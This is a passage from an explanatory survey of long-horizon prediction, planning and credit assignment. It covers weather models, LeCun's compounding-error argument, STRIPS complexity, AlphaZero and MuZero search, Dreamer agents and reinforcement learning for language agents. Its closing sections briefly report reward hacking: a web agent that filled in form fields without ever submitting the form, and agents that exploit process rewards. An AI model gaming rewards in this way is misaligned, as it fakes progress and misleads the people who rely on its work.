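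Sutton's remedy is to learn models that predict over longer stretches of time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) provided the basis for this with *options*, which are policies for acting over a period of time, each with a rule for when to stop. Their examples include picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city. A model of an option predicts the state in which the option will end and the reward collected along the way. For a patient, the option might be a ten-day course of antibiotics, and the model would predict her condition at the end without first predicting her temperature every six hours.

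A single ten-day prediction avoids feeding 40 six-hour predictions into one another, but the model has fewer examples to learn from, because each ten-day course provides 40 examples of a six-hour change and only one of a complete course. The prediction also assumes that her doctors follow the course to the end. If they might stop the drug on the third day because of a rash, they need a different model or a one-step model.

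### Ten days of weather in six-hour steps

Machine-learned weather forecasting is a good test of how serious the trap is, because many of its systems do what Sutton warns against. A well-known example is Google DeepMind's GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which takes the world's weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours from now. It represents the weather at each moment with 227 variables, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at about a million points around the globe. To forecast ten days ahead, GraphCast makes 40 of these predictions in a row, using its earlier outputs as input. Conventional forecasting systems also step forward in time, but they calculate each step from physical equations.

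Lam and colleagues reduced the drift by training the network on chains of predictions. They first penalised the error in a single step, then gradually lengthened the chain to 12 steps, or three days, and penalised the average error over all of them. As in DAgger, the network learns from inputs that contain its own earlier errors. The training targets come from recorded weather instead of an expert, but the record shows only what happened, not how the weather would have developed from the network's mistaken state.

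GraphCast had smaller errors than the European weather centre's leading single forecast on 90% of 1,380 comparisons across variables, heights and times up to ten days ahead. Versions that Lam and colleagues trained on shorter chains tended to be better at short range and worse at long range. Someone who judged the versions only by next-step error could therefore have chosen one that was worse for a ten-day forecast.

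Part of the gain came from blurring. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict half a storm in each, even though the storm will hit only one. The further ahead the forecast, the more uncertain such details become and the smoother the map gets. To see whether this explained GraphCast's lead, Lam and colleagues applied the best possible smoothing to both sets of forecasts. GraphCast was still more accurate in 88% of the comparisons, so most of its advantage must have come from something else.

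DeepMind's later systems avoid the half-storm by sampling possible futures. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, which adds random variation to the network at every six-hour step. The storm might hit the first town in one rollout and the second town in another. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, and Alet and colleagues evaluated FGN with 56 rollouts per forecast. If FGN's probabilities are right, 56 rollouts can estimate a 30% chance of rain with a standard error of about six percentage points, however many ways the weather could develop.

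FGN also provides some evidence about step size. Its predecessor, GenCast, forecast in 12-hour steps and was already better than the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. FGN takes twice as many steps to cover the same 15 days, yet it was more accurate than GenCast overall. FGN is also larger and trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size, but it does show that other improvements can outweigh the extra error from taking more steps.

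Researchers disagree about how much training on chained predictions matters. Alet and colleagues trained FGN on up to eight chained steps and found this "helpful, but not essential". *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calls such training critical for controlling the accumulation of error. It compares FengWu, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Microsoft's Aurora, which was trained on chained predictions. Both use six-hour steps, but only FengWu's energy drifts catastrophically at long range. The six-hour step alone therefore can't explain the drift, but the systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training made the difference. FGN depends less on chained training, possibly because each of its samples looks more like real weather than a blurred average does, which keeps its later inputs closer to those in its training data.

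Six-hour steps are still in use in 2026. Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, tested Nested-EAGLE on forecasts of up to 15 days. Over the United States, it could forecast wind near the ground at least two days further ahead than the US government's global model with the same accuracy. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were statistically indistinguishable beyond the fourth day. Nested-EAGLE produces one forecast rather than a sample of possible ones, and its forecasts still blur. It was good at predicting where storms would be but struggled with extreme rainfall, and the physics-based regional model whose data it trained on predicted rainfall amounts better.

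Smith and colleagues also started Nested-EAGLE from less accurate data about the United States than it was trained on. For wind speed near the ground, the extra error disappeared within the first six-hour step. After 30 hours, the only notable remaining differences were in temperature over high ground. For this kind of error, λ was well below 1. But the network had learned to correct a recurring fault in the starting data, and it may not correct its own mistakes equally well.

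The weather results show that the one-step trap is avoidable, at least for a system that only predicts. Forecasters have decades of detailed records, they can start a new forecast from fresh observations every few hours, and their forecasts don't change the weather. A planner, by contrast, has to predict the effects of actions it may never have tried. It also tends to choose the plan that looks best in its model, even when the plan looks good only because the model is wrong.

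### Must language models fail exponentially?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the pⁿ argument to language models. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. If e were 1%, a 500-token answer would be acceptable only 0.7% of the time. On this argument, a better model only delays the failure, because for any fixed e above zero, a long enough answer is almost certain to be unacceptable.

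The mathematics is right, but it depends on e staying the same from token to token. A 500-token proof might contain only five difficult choices, with almost every other token following from grammar or from a decision already made. If the model gets each difficult choice right 95% of the time and makes no errors elsewhere, it succeeds 77% of the time. Adding routine tokens to such an answer barely changes its chance of success. Even in an answer that never ends, the chance of success need not decline exponentially. If the chance of a fatal error at token t were 0.1/t², for example, the chance of success would never fall below 84%.

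Errors can also cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, perhaps because it has misunderstood what the user wants. Its average step accuracy is 99%, the same as a model that has an independent 1% chance of error at each step. But it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% for the other model. Average step accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how long a task a system can complete.

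Some mistakes can also be corrected. When a reasoning model works on a mathematics problem, only the final answer has to be right. The model can write a wrong line and correct it after reaching a contradiction, so an answer containing that line may still be acceptable. Sinha and colleagues note that language models can correct themselves, and they found that earlier mistakes did not make recent reasoning models more likely to make new ones. In such cases, e should count only the errors the model never corrects, which may be far fewer than the errors it makes.

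LeCun's worry has some theoretical support, though for a slower decline than he described. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as imitation learning, with the writers of the training text as the experts. If a model can represent the true distribution of text exactly, enough training data will make whole sequences accurate, with no penalty for length. But no real model can do this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that training may then select a model whose error, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to length. Changing the next-token objective cannot remove this growth in the worst case. Other training methods could in principle, but the known one takes too much computation to be practical.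 The result concerns how well a model imitates its training text, so it doesn't cover a system that can test its work.

Such testing can greatly reduce the work needed to complete a long task. A system with a step accuracy of 99% has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing a 1,000-step task without an error. If it checked only the final result and started again after each failure, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average. If it can instead check its work every 100 steps and return to the last correct point, each stretch of 100 steps succeeds 36.6% of the time and so takes 2.7 attempts on average. The whole task then takes about 27 of these shorter attempts, or at most about 2,700 steps. With checks at fixed intervals, the expected work grows in proportion to the length of the task, even though the model is no more accurate.

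This calculation assumes that every error is caught and can be undone. Programming often comes fairly close, because an agent can run tests and restore an earlier version of the code, although tests miss some faults. If checks catch 90% of errors immediately and the system fully repairs them, a 1% error rate becomes 0.1%, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. The remaining errors still compound as LeCun described. His argument is strongest for tasks where nobody can check the intermediate work, or where a mistake is permanent, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

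## What does planning require beyond accurate prediction?

Even with a perfect one-step model, which would avoid accumulating errors, a planner has to decide which sequences of actions to consider and how to compare the states they lead to. The rules of chess are such a model because they determine exactly which position follows each move, yet a beginner who has memorised them loses to almost anyone with experience.

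In section 1's example, with ten actions at each of six steps, a planner with a perfect model could find the best sequence by trying all million. With 12 steps, there would be a trillion. Many planners therefore estimate the *value* of a state, V(s), which is the total reward the system can still expect if it acts well from then on. A planner with such an estimate can look only two steps ahead. It examines 10 × 10 = 100 sequences, adds the reward along each one to the value of the state at its end, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Then it searches again from the new state. The whole task needs five searches of 100 sequences and a last one of ten, or 510 sequences.

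The quality of the plan now depends on V. If V were exactly right, the planner would only need to look one step ahead and compare ten numbers. If V can be wrong by up to e, the planner may choose an action up to 2e worse than the best one, because it may overrate a bad state by e and underrate a good one by e.

Whether accurate prediction is enough for planning depends on what the system predicts. A system that perfectly predicts the next state still has to work out which action to choose. If it perfectly predicts value, it has little left to do beyond picking the action with the highest value. Value is usually much harder to learn because the value of a state depends on everything the system does afterwards. The system can observe what follows each action, but it has to estimate value by searching or from the results of many earlier attempts.

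### A small planning problem

In *classical planning*, the whole state is known and the result of every action is certain. In a standard format called STRIPS, a problem consists of facts, actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives an example with three blocks. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. These three actions solve the problem:

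| Action | Preconditions | Facts made true | Facts made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C is clear; C is on A | C is on the table; A is clear | C is on A |
| Move B from the table to C | B is clear; C is clear; B is on the table | B is on C | B is on the table; C is clear |
| Move A from the table to B | A is clear; B is clear; A is on the table | A is on B | A is on the table; B is clear |

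The plan is short, but a planner that works on one half of the goal at a time can easily miss it. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B, then has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts with "B on C", it can do that immediately, but A is then under two blocks. Either way, it has to undo some of its work. This problem, known as the Sussman anomaly, arises even though the planner can predict the result of every move perfectly.

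Bylander's encoding uses 12 facts and 18 actions for three blocks. Ten blocks need 110 facts and 900 actions, but they can be arranged in almost 59 million ways. A planner could search outwards from the starting arrangement until it reached the goal. Helmert (2009) explains in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that planning takes time polynomial in the number of states, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

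### How hard planning can be

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, so an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for all the others. Researchers generally assume that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

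The result holds even though a STRIPS planner has complete information, its actions have certain results, and a plan of any length is acceptable. It also holds when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied actions with only one precondition and one effect. This case is NP-hard, so it too has no known efficient method, but its exact difficulty is still unknown.

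Planning is hard partly because a plan can be very long. If n true-or-false facts describe a state, there are at most 2ⁿ states. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, but it can still be enormous. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 moves with k discs, which is more than a million for 20 discs.

Partial observability also makes planning hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that, for a process like the one in section 1, a system that sees the whole state can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states by working backwards from the last step. If the system sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even over a limited number of steps. A policy then has to cover every possible history of observations, and with two possible observations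 at each of 20 steps there are over a million histories. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, considering only policies with a short description puts the problem in a lower complexity class, but even that class has no known efficient method.

If the usual assumption is right, no person, neural network or search program can solve every planning problem quickly. But these are worst-case results, and they don't show that the problems people care about are hard. To rearrange ten blocks, a planner can put them all on the table and build the goal towers from the bottom up, which never takes more than 18 moves. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard. Bylander also found that most STRIPS problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how often each kind of problem occurs. He expected research on general-purpose planning to split into the study of many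 special-purpose problems. A planner can also look for a good plan instead of the best one, as programs that play Go and chess do.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The best-known way to combine a learned predictor with search is the method behind DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network receives a position and returns two things: a probability for each move, which indicates how promising it is, and an estimate of the position's value. A *Monte Carlo tree search* then uses the network to explore a tree of possible futures that starts from the current position. For every move a in every position s of the tree, it stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has reached through that move. The search repeats the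 first three of these steps many times:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand and evaluate. Add the new position to the tree and run the network on it once to get its value and the probabilities of its moves.
3. Back up. Return along the path, add one visit to each move on it, and update each average with the new value.
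4. Play. When the simulations are finished, play the move with the most visits.

AlphaZero, a later program that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, gives each move the score

Q(s, a) + C(s) × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to moves from s. The factor C(s) is 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over a search of 800 simulations. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried.

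Suppose a search has made 100 visits to three moves, with values that run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win:

| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.5 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Pawn move | 0.3 | 16 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Rook sacrifice | 0.2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The next simulation tries the rook sacrifice, even though its average value is the lowest, because four visits are too few to rule it out. If two more visits leave its average at 0.30, its score drops to 0.66 and the search goes back to the knight move. If they instead reveal a strong continuation, its average rises and the sacrifice gets more visits.

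A good network lets the search skip most of the tree. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues compared AlphaZero with Stockfish, a leading chess program that then evaluated positions with a formula built by human experts. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but it won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network to evaluate positions, so both programs now combine search with learned predictions.

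### Searching in a learned model

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules of the game to work out each new position, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses a learned world model for all this. The model has three parts:

- a representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), which turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state
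- a dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), which takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state
- a prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), which gives the move probabilities and the value.

The search works much as before, except that each point in the tree holds a hidden state instead of a board position. Training unrolls the model for five steps along sequences of real actions and penalises errors in the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities. The hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the board, so it can omit any detail of the board or screen that doesn't affect these three quantities.

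MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it kept improving at Go as they increased its search time to ten seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. In 57 Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers suggest that MuZero's model of the Atari games may have been less accurate than its model of Go. If so, accumulating errors would have made deeper searches less useful.

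### The same network with and without search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's play. They entered its network in a tournament twice, once with search and once playing whichever move the network gave the highest probability. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search at five seconds a move. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

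The network alone was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, which scored 3,144 with its own search. With search, it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which scored 4,858 and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. No tournament could measure that figure reliably, but the difference is clearly very large, even though the network was trained partly to imitate the moves the search chose.

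Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took this kind of imitation much further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They collected positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. They used ordinary supervised learning to train a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

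The program reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a complete sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorization can't explain this result. Against other programs, however, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: humans resign lost positions, whereas other programs play on; the two groups' ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

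Their tournament also included two families of networks that had learned from self-play, with and without search:

| Player | Network that scores moves | Network that scores positions | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero. For both AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, search added more than 400 rating points to the better of each program's two networks. The searchless program was rated 2,299 in this tournament, and the version of Stockfish that supplied its labels was rated 2,711. At those ratings, the searchless program would score about 9% against that version of Stockfish.

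These gaps are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points, but that doesn't prove chess needs less planning than Go, because the networks, the amount of search and the opponents all differed, and frequent draws compress ratings in high-level chess. In both studies, search made a strong network much stronger.

### Where prediction ends and planning begins

Ruoss and colleagues' result shows that a single-step predictor can make good decisions in a multi-step task if its training labels already contain the results of planning. Stockfish did that planning when it labelled the training positions, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of search time on one processor. The network compresses this work into a function it can apply to new positions without looking ahead, which is why the researchers call the method "amortized" planning.

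This approach has limits that matter outside chess. It requires an existing planner good enough to label millions of examples, and Ruoss and colleagues think the network is unlikely to become much better than that planner. AlphaGo Zero learned without an existing planner to imitate. Its search usually chose better moves than its network did, so training the network on those moves improved it, which in turn made the search stronger.

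Choosing each move afresh also makes it hard to stick to a plan. The searchless program sometimes failed to finish off a won game because several moves all appeared certain to win, and it switched between different ways of winning. A win in three moves got the same label as a win in five. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all had predicted winning chances above 99%, so the program's games against people and bots were not entirely free of search. The program also could not plan to avoid a draw by repetition, because its input did not include the game's history.

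A network may also do something like search internally. Ruoss and colleagues used a transformer, and they note that its layers could learn to carry out the repeated computations that search involves. When they tested smaller networks of equal size, those with more layers generally played better, up to about 16 layers but not beyond that. This is consistent with some internal lookahead but far from proof of it, since extra layers help networks with many tasks that involve no search.

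Later work improved on these results. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, designed a network specifically for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it similar in size to their own network play better with less computation. In one example, a *fortress* (a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down), Monroe's network found the only move that held the draw and correctly judged the position as drawn. Conventional search can struggle with a fortress because looking further ahead only reveals more moves without progress. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17 to train a searchless network for any arrangement of the board, including positions unlike those it had seen, and concluded that such networks can recombine what they have learned.

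### Planning at several levels of detail

A person planning a journey first chooses a flight, then works out how to get to the airport, and leaves the individual footsteps until she is walking. This is *hierarchical planning*, and it can make a search much smaller. Suppose a task has 12 steps with ten possible actions at each, and the planner knows three intermediate states, or *subgoals*, that divide it into four stretches of three steps. Planning each stretch separately means considering 4 × 10³ = 4,000 sequences, compared with 10¹² for the whole task.

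The subgoals have to be good ones. In the blocks problem, "C on the table" is a good first subgoal, but "A on B" is a bad one because the planner will have to undo it. An outline may also be impossible to carry out in detail. The traveller might pick a flight, discover that no train reaches the airport in time, and have to choose another flight. Bylander mentions work by Bacchus and Yang on recognising problems where this can't happen because every outline that solves the problem can be turned into a detailed plan.

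The options introduced in section 3, such as a ten-day course of antibiotics, let a planner treat a long stretch of behaviour as a single action. With ten options that each last ten steps, a 60-step plan requires only six choices, so there are a million sequences to consider instead of 10⁶⁰. But the planner can find only plans built from its options, so it could not plan to change a drug partway through a fixed ten-day course.

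Finding useful options is a harder problem. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) suggested that systems may need to set their own subtasks to do this. They considered it clear in principle how to learn a model of a given option, but thought that researchers had explored this too little. They wrote that it "remains unclear" how to plan well with such models when the models are only approximate and the results of actions are uncertain. Language models can also supply subgoals, by outlining a task in words.

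### Why games suited these methods

AlphaZero had no subgoals or options. It searched one move at a time and relied on its value estimates for the rest of the game. Games made those estimates unusually easy to improve. The rules gave its search an exact model, so looking further ahead never introduced errors about what a move would do. Playing a new game required only computing time, and a disastrous move harmed no one. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. At the end of each game, the rules determined the winner, so nobody had to judge how good the result was.

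MuZero's search didn't need the rules of the game, but its training still required a clear score and many attempts at which it could safely fail. Even a version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of nonstop play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also left out games such as poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. MuZero's model predicts only one outcome for each action.

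The doctors treating the woman in section 1 have no exact model of how her throat infection will respond to a drug, and they can't return her to the first day to try a different one. They also have no clear score, because they must decide for themselves how much pain or expense a faster recovery is worth.

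## How can a system learn from results that arrive many steps later?

A classifier that trains on 10,000 labelled scans gets the correct answer for each one, but an agent that takes 10,000 actions to repair a program may get only a single pass or fail result at the end. To improve, the agent has to work out which actions mattered. This is the credit assignment problem from section 1.

### Four attempts at one task

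Suppose a household agent has to take a potato from the fridge, heat it and put it on the table. It gets a reward of 1 for putting a hot potato on the table and 0 for anything else. It makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Takes the potato | Heats it | Last action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Puts it on the table | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Puts it in the sink | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Puts it on the table | 0 |
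| 4 | No | No | Gives up | 0 |

The simplest approach, the *Monte Carlo* method, estimates the value of a state as the average reward from all the whole attempts that passed through it. The starting state is worth 1/4, holding a cold potato is worth 1/3, and holding a hot one is worth 1/2. Taking the potato and heating it both raised the value, so they were good actions even in attempt 2, which failed. The mistake in that attempt was the sink, which cut the value from 1/2 to 0.

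Four attempts are far too few for reliable averages, and longer tasks need more attempts. The reward depends on everything the agent does later, so a good early action is often followed by failure. The agent also learns nothing until an attempt ends.

*Temporal-difference learning* instead updates the value estimate after every step:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)].

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor from section 1. The bracket contains the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the next state. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and the agent succeeds three times in a row:

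| Estimates after | Start | Holding a cold potato | Holding a hot potato |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second success | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Third success | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Once the agent has learned that a hot potato is valuable, it can recognise a new way of heating one as a good action before the attempt ends. But the reward's effect moves back only one step per success, so it would take 1,000 successes to reach the first state of a 1,000-step task. The agent also learns from its own estimates, so an error in one can spread to others.

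Many systems therefore combine the two methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, called the λ-return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁].

Setting λ to 0 gives the temporal-difference target, and setting it to 1 gives the rewards the agent received. At λ = 0.95, the first success in the example would raise the value of the starting state to 0.45 instead of leaving it at 0.

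### Changing the policy directly

Value estimates don't choose actions by themselves. A *policy gradient* method changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∑ₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

The gradient term is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. The *advantage* Aₜ measures how much better the result was than expected. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In an *actor–critic* system, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates values, so Aₜ can be Gₜ − V(sₜ).

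Training a critic as large as a language model takes a lot of compute. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the potato example, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every action in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and every action in the others gets −0.58. GRPO therefore rewards heating the potato in attempt 1 and penalises it in attempt 2.

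Taking the potato still has a positive advantage of 0.19 when averaged over the three attempts that include it, so the method reinforces the right action on average. The conflicting signals only mean that the method needs more attempts. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that such conflicts were common when they used GRPO to train a small language model on simulated household tasks. At the peak, over 40% of the actions the model repeated in identical states received positive advantages in some attempts and negative ones in others.

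GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because no attempt is better than average. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail about 92% of the time.

### Why distant rewards can disappear

Discounting multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

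| γ | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps | Sum of all weights, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 0.997 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 333 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 10,000 |

The last column shows roughly how far ahead the system takes rewards into account. If γ is 0.99 and every step brings the same reward, the first 100 steps supply 63% of the total value and the first 500 supply over 99%.

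A γ closer to 1 extends this limit, but it also makes each value harder to estimate, because the value depends on more of what happens later. Language agents often receive one reward at the end of an episode, and their designers typically set γ to 1, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026). The reward then keeps its full weight however long the episode is, but the agent still has to learn which actions led to it.

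### Learning inside a world model

An agent can get more practice from each real attempt by learning a world model and practising inside it. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, does this with three parts:

- The world model compresses each observation into a short code. It predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues.
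- The critic estimates the value of each predicted state.
- The actor chooses actions.

DreamerV3 acts in the real environment and stores what happens. Training then simulates 15 steps ahead from stored moments, with the actor choosing the actions. The critic learns from λ-returns along these rollouts, and the actor learns by policy gradient. Short rollouts limit the build-up of prediction errors described in section 3, while the critic accounts for rewards after the fifteenth step. In the real environment, DreamerV3 uses the actor alone, without the tree search that MuZero performs before each move.

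Hafner and colleagues tested it on finding a diamond in the video game *Minecraft*. A player must collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and then dig deep underground, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. An episode could last 36,000 steps. The agent saw the screen and its inventory and had no human examples to learn from.

All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, each taking about nine days on one graphics processor. Three other reinforcement learning algorithms found none. Even at the end of training, however, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

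DreamerV3 received one point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, so it did not learn the task from the diamond alone. With its γ of 0.997, a diamond 24,000 steps away would have had a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³² at the start of an episode. The earlier milestones provided rewards close enough to learn from. The researchers also simplified crafting and made blocks easier to break, since an agent acting partly at random rarely holds down a key for long enough.

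Its successor, Dreamer 4, didn't play the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) first trained it to predict the video and imitate the players in 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then had it practice in its world model to improve. Using ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes, each lasting an hour and requiring more than 20,000 actions. It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed, in 29%. A fixed sequence of prompts guided it from one intermediate task to the next. The 0.7% isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because the controls and episode lengths differed.

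Learning from recordings could be useful for robots, since a half-trained robot may damage things, but that depends on how accurate the world model is. A person who tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model completed 14, but the model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds and items in the inventory sometimes changed. Practice in simulated futures has since become standard in reinforcement learning with world models, according to *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026), which reports a 4.5% higher score than the standard Dreamer method in one simple game.

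### From checkable answers to agents

Language models start with a large advantage over DreamerV3 because they have already learned from human text. Reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* trains them further on tasks whose results a program can check. For example, the model writes several replies to a mathematics problem with a known answer. The program checks each final answer, and a policy gradient method makes the tokens in the successful replies more likely.

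Nobody has to show the model how to reason during this training. If checking a calculation or trying a second method leads to more correct answers, the model learns to do so more often. Many reasoning models are trained this way, including DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025.

Training an agent extends the process over many turns. The agent might search a codebase, edit files and run programs before tests check the result. *ECHO* (2026) cites work that has improved agents for search, coding and research in this way. An agent can learn from success only if it sometimes succeeds, so developers usually train it on worked examples first, as *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) notes.

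### Rewards for outcomes and for steps

An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, while a *process reward* scores the steps along the way. *VeriGate* (2026) summarises the usual trade-off. Outcome rewards are hard to cheat if the check is sound, but they don't identify the useful steps. Process rewards do, but they often come from another neural network, which can be wrong and which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

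Process rewards can help. Chen and colleagues describe an influential comparison by Lightman and colleagues on mathematics problems, in which a reward model trained on judgements of every step significantly outperformed one trained on final answers. But judging every step required 800,000 human labels, and collecting that many for each kind of agent task would be impractical.

Process rewards can also provide a signal when outcome rewards provide none. *RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that solved almost none of its software repair tasks. Training on outcomes left the model's behaviour unchanged. Training with process rewards made it investigate, test and edit more, but the experiment didn't show that it fixed more bugs.

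An agent may learn to collect rewards for individual steps without finishing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent that was rewarded for filling in a form and learned to keep filling in fields without ever submitting it. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds would prevent this, but an agent that always fails would then get no reward, which is the original problem with outcome rewards.

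*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar problem in training a video-editing agent. After 30 updates, the agent's process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell, probably because it spent too many of its limited turns on inspection and reflection, which the process reward encouraged. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed this. On the first three types of task, the agent then scored 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the process reward made little measurable difference.

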